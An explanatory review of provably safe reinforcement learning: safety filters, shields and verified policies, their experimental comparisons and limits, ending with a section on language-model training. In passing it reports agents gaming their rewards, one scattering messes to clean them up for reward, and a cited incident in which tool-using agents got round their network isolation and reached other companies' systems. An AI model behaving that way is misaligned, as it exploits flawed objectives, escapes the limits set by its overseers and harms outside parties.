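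When a verified policy allows a set of actions in each state, the proof covers every action in the set, so the learner can optimise any reward within it without a new proof. A trusted teacher or fallback policy usually recommends only one action in each state. To improve on that policy, the learner has to take other actions, and each departure needs its own evidence of safety, such as SOOPER's cost estimates.

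The value of this freedom depends on the size of the approved set. Hsu and colleagues show that if a filter blocks only actions that would take the agent out of the maximal safe set, the best policy under the filter performs as well as the best safe policy. In practice, approved sets are often smaller. Fulton and Platzer's model lets the car hold its relative speed only when that speed is zero, so a car 100 metres behind the leader and closing at 1 metre per second is not allowed to keep closing at that speed. An engineer could also prove that an always-braking controller is safe, but it would leave the learner nothing to decide. Hsu and colleagues describe prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe opening on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

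## How do verified and unverified methods compare in experiments?

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) directly compared eight methods on two simulated control tasks. For each method, they trained ten agents from different random seeds and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. An episode counted as safe only if every step was safe.

In one task, a simple vehicle had to follow a wavy line for 20 seconds. The line swings 2.5 metres to either side of the lane's centre, but the lane extends only 1.8 metres each way, so an agent that followed the line exactly would leave the lane. In the other task, a drone had to fly a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 metres, half a metre above a ceiling it must not cross.

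Four of the methods come without a proof. Two of them penalise each unsafe step, one by 1 point and the other by 1,000. The other two are a Lagrangian method and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), both with a cost budget of zero. The remaining four methods check the agent's actions against a model: a control barrier function filter, model predictive shielding, and two versions of Yun and colleagues' method, PS2-RL. The errors in the table are root-mean-square distances from the reference path.

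| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: lateral error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Barrier function filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
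| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

A vehicle that ignored the line and drove straight down the middle of the lane would have a lateral error of about 1.77 metres. The best possible safe result is about 0.35 metres, which a vehicle would get by following the line where it could and otherwise driving along the edge of the lane. PS2-RL with a learned backup came fairly close to this result. The high-penalty agents were about halfway between the two figures, and the barrier function filter did little better than a vehicle that ignored the line.

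The poor results for the Lagrangian method and CPO fit the earlier evidence that both perform poorly with a budget of zero. At its worst, CPO took the vehicle 77 metres beyond the edge of the lane. But tuning may explain part of the gap. Yun and colleagues gave the rival methods PS2-RL's settings wherever these applied, and tried only two penalties, one a thousand times the other. A penalty in between might have kept the vehicle safe with a smaller error, although finding it would have taken some unsafe training runs.

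### How PS2-RL works

PS2-RL starts from a small region that an engineer can prove safe. For the vehicle, this region is steady driving at about 5 metres per second within about 20 centimetres of the lane's centre, and a simple linear controller can keep the vehicle there indefinitely. Reinforcement learning then trains a backup policy to reach this region quickly without leaving the lane. The policy receives a reward of βᴺ if it arrives safely after N steps and zero if it fails. With β at 0.92, the reward is 0.66 for arriving after 5 steps and 0.29 after 15.

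While the vehicle is driving, a computer simulates the backup policy one second ahead, 20 times a second. It allows only actions that leave the backup policy able to keep the vehicle safe, and replaces any other action with the nearest allowed one. The backup policy is a neural network, but nobody has to verify it, because any state from which the simulation shows it failing is outside the approved set. Yun and colleagues proved that the vehicle then stays in its lane, provided that the equations of motion are exact, the vehicle starts where the backup policy works, and the computer makes decisions often enough.

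A better backup policy enlarges the approved set and gives the learner more freedom. The learned backup policy reached the safe region within one second from 33% of the states in a grid, compared with 23% for a hand-designed controller. This was enough to reduce the lateral error from 0.97 to 0.53 metres. For the drone, the learned policy could recover from 84% of the test states instead of 60%, and from 69% instead of 36% of those near the ceiling. In a separate test with three seconds to recover, a learned backup policy covered 98% of the vehicle's maximal safe set at 5 metres per second.

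The safety comes from the filter, not from what the agent has learned. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from their best trained drone agent, it crossed the ceiling in every one of 1,000 episodes, by an average of 0.49 metres, almost the full height of the forbidden part of the loop. The agent had never needed to learn to stay below the ceiling because the filter had always corrected it. When they added the filter to an agent that had trained without it, that agent was safe in every episode, but training with the filter reduced the position error by 45%.

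### What does a perfect test record show?

On the vehicle task, the high-penalty agents had no failures in 10,000 episodes, matching PS2-RL's safety record without a model of the vehicle or a proof of safety. These test results alone give no reason to prefer either method on safety.

However, 1,000 independent episodes without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that an agent's failure rate is below about 0.3%. At 20 seconds per episode, that could still mean a failure every two hours of driving. In the drone task, the least safe of the ten high-penalty agents did fail at a similar rate, in 0.2% of its episodes. An agent with that failure rate has about a 14% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a failure.

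Pooling the ten vehicle agents gives a tighter limit of about 0.03% on their average failure rate. But a designer who trains an eleventh agent needs to know how often training produces an unsafe one, and ten successes in ten training runs are consistent with up to 26% of runs doing so. Every test also used the same wavy line, so the results are little evidence of how the agents would behave on a different one.

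The same statistical limits apply to PS2-RL's perfect record, but PS2-RL also has a theorem that covers every permitted starting state and any line the vehicle might have to follow. The tests are still a useful check on the program, which examines the simulated escape route only at separate points in time and finds the nearest allowed action only to within a small tolerance. A large error from either source would probably have appeared in the 10,000 episodes.

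### Why did model predictive shielding fail?

Model predictive shielding also has a safety proof, yet its vehicle left the lane in 2.2% of episodes, by up to 0.67 metres. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues explain the method in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Before each action, a computer predicts the resulting state and simulates a backup policy from there. If the backup policy reaches a safe resting state within a fixed number of steps, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. By the same induction as for the car, the agent always has a working backup policy.

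Yun and colleagues think the failures came from "chattering". The learned policy had trained without the shield, so it kept steering towards the forbidden part of the line. The vehicle ran along the edge of the lane while control switched abruptly between the two policies.

Switching alone can't break the induction, however often it happens, so one of the proof's assumptions must also have failed. The starting states are a possible cause. All the methods started only from states that PS2-RL's backup policy could recover from. Model predictive shielding used a different recovery policy, which may not have been able to recover from all of them. In a state where recovery was impossible, the program used a simple controller as a best effort, and no proof covers that case.

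On the drone task, model predictive shielding had no failures, but its position error was more than three times that of PS2-RL. The shield often took over while the drone was still far below the ceiling.

### The 2018 car experiment

Fulton and Platzer ran one of the first comparisons of verified and unverified methods, using their model of adaptive cruise control. They trained an ordinary Q-learning agent and one restricted by the verified policy, then ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states, leaving out states from which even full braking would end in a crash. A run counted as steady if the car neither crashed nor lost the lead car.

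| Training steps | Verified: crashed | Verified: fell behind | Verified: steady | Ordinary: crashed | Ordinary: fell behind | Ordinary: steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 12,538 | 310 | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The verified learner never crashed, as the theorem predicts, but after 1,000 training steps it fell behind from 98% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer's table shows nearly six times as many fall-behind states for it as for the ordinary learner, although they wrote that it met "significantly fewer fall-behind states". It was more likely than the ordinary learner to follow steadily, as they wrote, but did so from fewer than 4% of the starting states even after 100,000 steps.

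These figures probably reflect the restriction more than the learning. In 1,000 steps, an agent can try an action in at most 8% of the states, so most of its table would still have been blank. The verified policy permits braking more freely than acceleration, so a poorly trained agent tends to fall behind under it, whereas it tends to crash without the restriction. The ordinary learner still crashed from 82% of the starting states after 100,000 steps, so it is a weak baseline. The experiment is a good check of the theorem but weak evidence that verification helps an agent learn.

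### A shield that changes during training

Fulton and Platzer's approved actions stayed fixed throughout training. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents REVEL, a method in which the shield improves along with the learner. REVEL pairs a neural network with a simple verified controller. It uses the network's action if a worst-case model shows that every possible next state lies within the controller's proven safe region, and the controller's action otherwise.

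After each round of learning, REVEL fits a new controller that imitates the network as closely as it can while remaining provably safe. The new controller has its own safe region, which can suit the network's current behaviour better than the previous region. REVEL never has to verify the network, which matters because the best verification tools of the time failed to verify any of the networks within half an hour.

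Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with CPO and with DDPG, an ordinary learning algorithm to which they added a penalty for violations. REVEL guarantees that no violations occur during training, while CPO and DDPG each had violations on eight of the ten tasks. On a cruise-control task, where the car ahead could speed up or slow down at any time, CPO averaged 673 violations per training run and DDPG averaged 4. On a pendulum task, CPO averaged 9,906 and DDPG averaged 92. Although CPO was designed for safe exploration, it sometimes had far more violations than an ordinary algorithm with a simple penalty.

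REVEL matched or beat DDPG on seven tasks. It did better than CPO on four tasks and slightly worse on two. It also did better on four tasks than a version whose shield never changed. On the cruise-control task, it closed the gap faster and braked later than that version.

The safety guarantee required a lot of manual work and computation. Anderson and colleagues built a worst-case model by hand for each task. On eight of the ten tasks, computing new shields took 87% of the training time on average, and more than seven hours on the slowest of these.

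Later tests were less favourable to REVEL. Banerjee and colleagues ran it on five tasks from earlier work, including Anderson and colleagues' own, and it earned less reward than CPO on four of them. Its results also varied widely between runs.

### Which way of blocking works best?

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three ways of restricting an agent: replacement, projection and masking. All three used the same set of approved actions, so only the method of restriction differed. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and steadying a simplified drone that could move only in a vertical plane. They trained five versions of common learning algorithms on each task, with ten random seeds per version.

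The restricted agents never violated safety, while the unrestricted agents kept violating it even after their learning had levelled off. The unrestricted agents used ordinary algorithms, not constrained ones, so the result doesn't show how a Lagrangian method would have performed.

On the drone task, replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one earned the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions. Projection did worse, partly because it moves the agent to the edge of the approved set, where few safe actions may remain on the next step. Rounding errors also sometimes kept the computer from finding a solution, so the researchers needed a fallback.

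They then subtracted a fixed penalty whenever the filter intervened. With this change, both replacement and projection earned more than the average for the unrestricted agents. Because the filter kept the agent safe, the penalty only had to discourage the agent from relying on the filter, so its exact size was less critical.

In these tasks, the agent earns the most reward by staying close to a steady, upright state, which is also the safest. Staying safe is therefore likely to reduce the reward less than in a task like Yun and colleagues' loop, where maximizing reward would take the drone through the ceiling.

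### Exact and approximate checks

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) bears on how accurate a filter has to be. It tested two filters on a simulated car from Safety-Gymnasium. The car had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and drive quickly around a circle between walls in the other. Both filters used the same learned fallback policy and differed only in how they determined when to use it.

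- The approximate filter relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the car could still stay safe, much like a safety critic.
- The exact filter simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy. It allowed the action only if the simulated car came to a safe stop. The pillars and walls don't move, so a stationary car stays safe.

Across five random seeds per task, agents with the exact filter had no violations during training. Those with the approximate filter had some, but fewer than CPO or an ordinary algorithm that ended the episode after each violation. Both filters used a neural network for the fallback policy, so the difference came from checking the network's plan instead of relying on its estimate.

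The filters did not reduce the final reward. On the goal task, agents with either filter did as well as the ordinary agents, and CPO matched them only after much longer training. On the circle task, agents with the exact filter learned fastest and earned the most reward. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because the fastest route runs close to the walls, so an unfiltered agent wastes much of its training on crashes.

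### Does safety cost performance?

A perfect filter blocks only actions that lead out of the maximal safe set. Oh and colleagues proved that the best policy under such a filter performs as well as the best safe policy, and that a learner can find it. To the learner, the filter is part of the environment, where an unsafe action has the same effect as some safe one. An algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary problem will therefore find the best safe policy here, even if it is given no information about the filter.

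Under the theorem, a safe agent can still earn less reward than an unsafe one. In Yun and colleagues' vehicle task, an agent can follow the line exactly only by leaving the lane, so any safe agent loses some reward. Real filters are also rarely perfect. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard exact method for computing the maximal safe set does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, and their car had more than 40 sensor readings.

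Most practical filters therefore use a smaller approved set, and the loss in performance can be large. On the vehicle task, the three model-based methods with perfect safety records had lateral errors of 0.53 to 1.75 metres, compared with 1.11 metres for the high-penalty agents. On the drone task, the barrier function filter could adjust only the drone's thrust, not its rotation, so it could not use the manoeuvres that the loop required.

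*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason for excessive caution. These filters usually check whether a backup manoeuvre would work, not whether the agent's own plan is safe. Suppose a robot is about to steer around a post and its backup policy is to brake. Once the robot is too close to stop, the filter will intervene, even if the robot could easily steer past.

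Banerjee and colleagues studied this problem in a task where an agent had to pass through openings in two rotating walls to reach a goal. With ordinary model predictive shielding, the backup policy kept moving the agent away from the first wall, and most agents never learned to get through. Their variant replaces the backup action with a short plan chosen to earn reward while keeping the backup policy available. In the hardest version of the task, for an agent that could accelerate in any direction, this raised the average return from −0.9 to 13.0 and cut interventions from 240 to 24 per episode. The disadvantage is that planning is slow, at about 0.4 seconds per plan.

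They also tested CPO, a Lagrangian method and a penalised agent. On all eight tasks with moving obstacles, these agents ended with negative returns, because they had learned from heavy penalties to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles. Results were much closer on the five tasks without moving obstacles. On three of these, all three unverified methods matched the new shield's return with no violations. On another, CPO and the Lagrangian method had returns over 60% higher than the new shield's, but averaged 0.9 and 6.4 violations per episode respectively.

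Verification therefore seems to reduce reward only slightly when the approved set is large and the agent trains with the filter on, but the agent can lose most of its reward when the backup policy is crude. Unverified methods can do as well on easy tasks, but a designer may not know beforehand which tasks are easy.

### An advantage in information

All of these comparisons took place in simulation, and the verified methods had information that most of the unverified ones did not. PS2-RL used the exact equations that moved the simulated vehicle. Oh and colleagues' exact filter could run the simulator forward before each action, whereas the penalised and Lagrangian agents had to learn about danger from their own violations. Part of the difference in safety may therefore come from having an accurate model rather than from verification. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give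 an unverified planner the same model.

These tests also couldn't reveal a mistake in the model, because the simulator followed the same equations or stayed within the model's limits. A 100% safety record in such a test shows that the program works as designed, but not that the design suits a real vehicle. Yun and colleagues list hardware tests as future work. Krasowski and colleagues found only a few physical experiments in their survey of verified methods.

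## What can go wrong when the policy has been verified?

A safety proof applies to a real machine only as far as its assumptions hold. In the lane-following test, a vehicle under model predictive shielding left its lane in 2.2% of episodes, although the method has a valid proof. Critics of verified policies raise several objections of this kind, most of which have at least a partial answer.

### When the world departs from the model

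Justified Speculative Control can respond to a wrong model only after an observation has contradicted it. Suppose the follower is 25.4 metres behind the leader and closing at 10 metres per second. The verified policy allows it to accelerate for one second, which should leave it 14.4 metres behind and closing at 12 metres per second, with exactly enough room to brake. If a patch of oil shortens the gap by another 2 metres, the model monitor returns false, but by then even full braking ends in a collision at about 4.5 metres per second.

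Letting the agent take any action after a failed check is debatable. A model that is slightly wrong about the brakes is still a better guide than no model, and braking is still sensible when the gap is short. No safety theorem covers the agent after a failed check. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the agent, once it was outside the model, for getting closer to states that the model describes. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* describes a more cautious design, in which a fallback policy takes control after a failed check.

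To test the original method, Fulton and Platzer moved the simulated cars 2 units closer together on a random 5% of steps. They trained agents for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps and ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states. The verified agents crashed from 3, 7 and 5 of these states respectively, while the ordinary Q-learning agents crashed from more than 10,500 each time. However, the verified agents also fell too far behind from over 96% of the starting states. A car that far back can lose 2 units of distance without hitting the car ahead, which probably explains much of the difference in crashes.

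The variant that steers back towards modelled states crashed from slightly fewer starting states than the original method at all three disturbance rates: 2 against 3 with disturbances on 5% of steps, 16 against 18 with 25%, and 34 against 41 with 50%. However, two random counts about as large as 34 and 41 would often differ by 7 or more by chance.

Sensor noise can also make the model monitor raise false alarms. In Fulton and Platzer's simplest example, the monitor requires the measured speed and position to equal the predicted ones exactly. With any measurement noise, this check would almost always fail, so the agent would almost always be free to do anything. A usable model therefore needs a tolerance. If it is too narrow, false alarms still remove the agent's limits when those limits are justified. A wider tolerance makes the verified policy more restrictive, because the policy has to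 allow for the whole range of errors.

### Keeping several models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaces the single model with a set of candidate models, each with its own equations, controller, proof and monitors. The agent may take only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and it discards a candidate as soon as an observation contradicts it.

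Suppose the engineer knows that the car's brakes reduce the closing speed by 3, 4 or 5 metres per second each second, but not which. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the three models require gaps of 35, 29 and 25.4 metres before the car may accelerate, so at first the car needs a gap of 35 metres. If it then brakes for one second and the closing speed falls to 5, only the third model fits, and from then on 25.4 metres is enough at a closing speed of 10. One version of the algorithm looks for safe actions that will distinguish between the models, since ruling one out may give the agent more freedom.

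Fulton and Platzer wrote programs that change a model and its proof together, so the engineer doesn't have to prove every candidate safe from scratch. One adds a noise term to the equations and adjusts the controller to match. Another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle. A third uses recorded data to build a model with linear equations and a controller for it.

The new method was tested on cruise control with an unknown factor that made the car's acceleration stronger or weaker than the controller commanded. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than Justified Speculative Control. It also earned considerably more reward.

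The safety theorem requires one of the candidate models to be accurate. In the test, the unknown factor stayed constant within each episode. But if rain reduces the car's braking from 5 to 4 halfway through a journey, the agent will already have discarded the model with a value of 4, and the next time it brakes it will discard the last one too. In the published pseudocode, an agent with no models left may take any action, which puts it in the same position as an agent under Justified Speculative Control. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set at the start of each new subtask, such as when a car has cleared a junction and approaches a pedestrian crossing, but someone has to decide when a new subtask begins.

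Adding more candidate models makes it more likely that one of them is right, but leaves fewer actions that are safe under all of them. The designer still has to imagine how the world might differ from the original model.

### Shields built from samples

Probabilistic shields rely on the probability that each action leads to each next state, which engineers usually estimate from data. Using the observed frequency as the estimate can be badly misleading. If an action has not caused a crash in 100 tries, its observed crash rate is zero. But suppose the model contains 1,000 such probabilities and the designer wants 95% confidence that all the estimates are right at once. With a standard statistical interval, the true crash probability could then be as high as 10%. Reducing this limit to 0.1% would take about 10,000 tries without a crash.

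The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use such intervals and allow only behaviour that stays within the risk limit for all probabilities within them. With the chosen confidence, all the true probabilities lie inside their intervals, and the limit then holds in the real environment too.

In tests on small simulated problems, including a version of Pac-Man, robust shields met the safety requirement, while shields built from observed frequencies often missed it when samples were few. Agents with robust shields earned less reward when samples were few, and in the slippery version of Pac-Man the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. As the number of samples rose, up to 20,000 per state-action pair, the agents' reward approached that achieved with a shield that had perfect knowledge.

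With this method, a designer can calculate exactly how much data a guarantee needs, but the guarantee still depends on two assumptions. Because no number of samples can prove that a transition never happens, the designer must either know which transitions are possible or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. The samples must also cover dangerous actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took theirs from a simulator, but an engineer without one would have to collect them on a real machine.

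### From images to positions

The car's safety formula refers to a gap and a closing speed, but many agents receive camera images. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021) connected images to safety formulas with an object detector, a neural network that finds the positions of objects in an image. They trained the detector before the agent started learning. They needed only one picture of each relevant object, which they pasted onto a background to make artificial training images.

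When the agent proposes an action, the detector extracts the positions of the safety-relevant objects, and a controller monitor derived from a verified model checks the action. If the action fails the check, the program replaces it with a random safe one. The agent still learns from the whole image, so it can pursue rewards that depend on objects the detector was never trained to find.

The proof allows for small errors by adding a margin. If the detector can misplace each car by up to half a metre, it can misjudge the gap by up to a metre, so the follower needs 26.4 metres instead of 25.4 before it may accelerate.

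Hunt and colleagues compared their method with ordinary PPO on four tasks. The figures are medians over at least four training runs.

| Task | Unsafe actions in training, PPO | Unsafe actions, verified | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect crosses and avoid circles | 14,108 | 0 | 10 | 14.5 |
| Follow a car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
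| Clear up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the last task, the agent could cheat by hitting an obstacle to scatter new messes, then clearing them up for reward. The filter made this impossible. But neither agent learned the last two tasks well. PPO also received no separate safety signal, so it's a weak baseline.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the detector's errors never exceed the margin. Hunt and colleagues call this assumption strong, because nobody has a method for verifying it and there is no compelling evidence that detectors fail only in this way. Still, no guarantee is possible without some assumption about the detector's faults. If the detector misses a pedestrian entirely, a margin for position errors doesn't help, because the monitor receives a description of an empty road and allows the car to accelerate, which would be safe if the description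 were accurate. The tests used simple two-dimensional graphics, in which a detector is much less likely to miss an object than on a street at night.

### When the agent cannot tell where it is

Another way to deal with poor information is to keep track of every state the agent might be in. Carr, Jansen and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built shields that allow an action only if the agent can stay safe whichever of these states it is in.

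Suppose a robot starts in cell 1 of a corridor with a pit in cell 5, and each step forward moves it one or two cells. After one step it could be in cell 2 or 3, and after two it could be in cell 3, 4 or 5. The shield therefore blocks the second step unless the robot observes something that rules out cell 3.

This method requires a model of which transitions and observations are possible, but not how probable they are. If the only aim is to avoid bad states, the model can include some transitions that never happen. Across six small simulated tasks, agents without a shield had a violation in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and agents with a shield had none.

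Carr, Jansen and colleagues also tried removing the shield after 1,000 episodes. When they switched it off suddenly, the agents had violations in 1,867 episodes. When they phased it out gradually, so that agents increasingly experienced the consequences of their own unsafe choices, violations occurred in only 27. A designer who finds a shield too restrictive could therefore use it temporarily to train the agent, but the agent then loses its safety guarantee.

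A shield that ignores probabilities may block nearly every useful action if the vision system could confuse any two positions, however rarely, because no observation would ever rule a position out. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) instead use labelled images to estimate how often the vision system confuses each state with another. They put an interval around each rate and use these intervals to calculate a range of beliefs about where the agent is.

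One of their test cases is an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the aircraft is near the left edge and an 80% chance that it is in the centre. The camera software then reports "centre". It does so 95% of the time when the aircraft is in the centre and about 5% of the time when it is near the left edge, though the data are consistent with an error rate anywhere from 2% to 10%. With the 5% estimate, the chance that the aircraft is near the edge falls to 1.3%, but with the worst-case 10% it falls only to 2.6%. If steering left must be safe with a probability of at least 98%, a shield that relied on the 5% estimate would allow it, while Scarbro and Mangal's would not.

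The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and assumes that the true error rates stay inside the intervals. Fog could push the error rates outside the intervals if the labelled images didn't include any. The version with the guarantee was also too slow for the largest models tested. A faster version, which samples possible beliefs instead of bounding them all, could handle these models but has no guarantee.

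### Harms that nobody wrote down

Fulton and Platzer's specification for the car requires only that the gap to the car ahead never fall below zero, and it doesn't cover the car behind. The verified policy always permits full braking, so a learner could brake hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind, and the theorem would still be true. Könighofer and colleagues point out more generally that a shield cannot protect an agent from a danger that its model leaves out. Optimising may even lead an agent to exploit such an omission, as the chiller controller did when it ran its plant exactly at a sensor's limit.

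A policy can also meet its safety specification without being useful. For example, a delivery drone can avoid collisions by never taking off. A shield can't easily enforce a rule that the drone must eventually arrive, because a slow drone hasn't broken the rule as long as it can still arrive. The shield can keep the drone out of states from which arrival is impossible, for instance by not letting it drain its battery. Carr, Jansen and colleagues show that an agent restricted in this way will reach its goal with probability 1 if it keeps trying every permitted action, but they give no limit on how long this takes.

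Unverified methods have the same weakness, since a designer who forgets the lorry will also leave it out of the cost function. Verification does reduce how much a person has to write down. In the approach Mitsch describes, the engineer states only the plain requirement, such as never colliding, and the conditions needed to meet it later, such as the gap a car needs before it may accelerate, are derived in the proof. In many other specification languages, someone has to write those conditions by hand. A designer can also keep ordinary penalties as a soft constraint on harms that the specification doesn't cover.

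None of this reveals a harm nobody has thought of. Finding such harms takes simulation, accident reports and people who know the job. It is even harder for a chatbot, because its harms can't be reduced to a single measurement such as the distance between two cars.

### Too much computation, too little freedom

Solving a shield's game takes time proportional to the size of the model, but each added variable multiplies the number of states.

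The computation needed for a shield grows even faster with the size of the problem when the agent is unsure of its state, because the shield then has to consider sets of states. A robot on an eight-by-eight grid has only 64 possible positions, but these form about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible sets. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, split such problems into parts and compute a shield for each. Each 16-cell quarter of the grid has only 65,535 possible sets, not counting the neighbouring cells it must include so that its shield accounts for where an exit leads. Carr and colleagues report that this handles environments a hundred times larger than earlier methods could. The method depends on the problem dividing naturally, for example into separate rooms, or into fuel use and collisions when these are independent.

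Theorem proving avoids listing states. Hunt and colleagues point out that once a proof exists, checking an action means evaluating a single formula, which takes very little time even when there are many objects. Finding the proof is hard because verifying systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. The main automatic alternative calculates all the states a neural network and its surroundings could reach, but according to Mitsch its guarantees last only seconds in practice, which isn't much use for a flight of several hours.

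A shield that is practical to compute may approve too few actions. Könighofer and colleagues show the effect with a simulated drone that delivers a package in gusty wind. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings. A shield that allowed no risk over the next 20 steps sent it the long way round and reduced its reward. With shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk, it flew between the buildings slightly farther from the walls, and it learned faster and received more reward than with no shield or the zero-risk shield. In return, the designer had to accept some collisions. Where that isn't acceptable, the remedy is to prove that actions are safe under wider conditions, and Mitsch lists techniques that search automatically for the widest such conditions for each action.

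### Who writes the proofs?

Proofs have required a lot of expert work. The ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours, and Hunt and colleagues note that each new kind of environment needs its own verified model. A company that wants to control hundreds of different buildings could hardly pay for that much work.

That cost is now falling. By autumn 2026, AI systems were writing long computer-checked proofs of difficult mathematical theorems.

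A proof about a car that brakes and accelerates is tiny next to these. It needs different skills, such as finding invariants for differential equations, but labour is unlikely to remain the main obstacle for long. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a small, well-tested program checks every step. Some existing methods would also become more practical if proofs took little work. An engineer could keep hundreds of candidate models, where Fulton and Platzer had a handful, and verify the policy again each time the machine changed.

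A proof checker establishes only that the conclusion follows from the premises. No measurement could show that mathematicians' agreed definition of a prime number is mistaken, but a proof about a car has premises that describe how its tyres and brake pads behave, and only measurement can support those.

Making proofs easier to produce could also create a new risk. The safety claim for the car begins with a condition on the starting state. If that condition is impossible to meet, such as a gap that is both above 10 metres and below 5, the claim is true of every controller, including one that always accelerates. Someone who worked on the proof for weeks would probably notice this, but someone who got it from an AI system in a minute might not, unless they read the theorem statement carefully. AI systems can also help by fitting models to data or searching for missing cases, but the evidence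 for a model still has to come from the real car and road.

### Has the ad hoc knowledge only moved?

Each of these methods depends on an assumption that nobody has proved: the braking force in the basic car model, the list of candidates in the 2019 method, the set of possible transitions in robust shields, and the accuracy of the detector in Hunt and colleagues' method. If ad hoc knowledge is guidance that no proof supports, these assumptions are ad hoc too. A critic can therefore say that Fulton and Platzer moved ad hoc knowledge from the policy to the model rather than replacing it.

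Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) observe in *RECREG* that classical shields often rely on pessimistic assumptions about the environment, drawn from prior knowledge, which makes them suitable only for known environments or simple specifications. Their own system's guarantee weakens as that knowledge is removed. If the designer knows the exact transition probabilities, the agent stays within a chosen level of risk from the start of training. If the agent has to estimate them, the guarantee becomes statistical. If it learns only a safety critic, the theory guarantees only that the critic will eventually become accurate, and the agent may have accidents before then.

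Defenders of verification reply that a model's assumptions are explicit, so people can check them and software can monitor them while the machine runs. If the model assumes that the brakes slow the car at 5 metres per second squared, an engineer can measure this on a track. No such test can show that a crash penalty of 10,000 points is correct, because the right number depends on facts that the agent has yet to learn.

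Explicitness is a good reason to prefer verification to tuning penalties, but other approaches are explicit too. A building operator's temperature limit is just as easy to read, and the SOOPER paper also lists its assumptions. Verification adds a reliable step from the assumptions to the rule. The rule "accelerate if the gap exceeds 15 metres" is explicit, but it causes a collision at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, and few people would notice that by reading it. A proof rules out this kind of mistake. The engineer then has fewer things to get right, and most of them are measurable facts about the world rather than judgements about what the agent should do.

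Monitoring is a less complete answer. Mitsch presents runtime monitors as a way to make the assumption behind a proof explicit in the running system, and they work well for some assumptions. If brakes wear out gradually, a monitor can detect it the first time the car slows gently with plenty of room ahead. If the car meets ice at full speed, the warning comes too late. If the camera software overlooks a pedestrian, there may be no warning, because the monitor gets its positions from the same software, and a road that appears to stay empty is consistent with the model. No monitor can detect a problem with the lorry behind, because the model has no variable for it.

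The objection therefore seems weakest for cars, trains and aircraft when engineers can measure their mechanics in advance and sensors measure the relevant quantities directly. It is much stronger when safety depends on recognising objects or on having listed every harm. In those cases, the designer of a verified system relies on much the same unproved judgement as a designer who chooses a penalty, and having a proof may make that judgement easier to overlook.

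## Does the argument extend to language models?

Developers train language models such as Claude and ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning, so the terms of the car example carry over. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the model itself. But nobody can write "harmful answer" as an inequality, the way an engineer writes "gap below zero". Developers rely on people who compare pairs of answers, on written principles, on example documents, and on other models that judge answers. No proof supports any of these, so in Fulton and Platzer's terms they are all ad hoc.

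Accidents during training matter less for a chatbot than for a car, because a harmful answer that no user reads does no damage. Agents that can use tools are an exception. Shen (2026, *Shortcuts and Boundaries*) cites an incident in which agents searching for task solutions got round their network isolation and reached other companies' systems. A harder problem than training accidents is whether a model that behaved well in training will behave well in situations that training didn't cover.

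### A budget for harmful answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. This single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separated the two, as a constrained Markov decision process separates reward from cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat *Safe RLHF* as the representative attempt to balance helpfulness and harmlessness.

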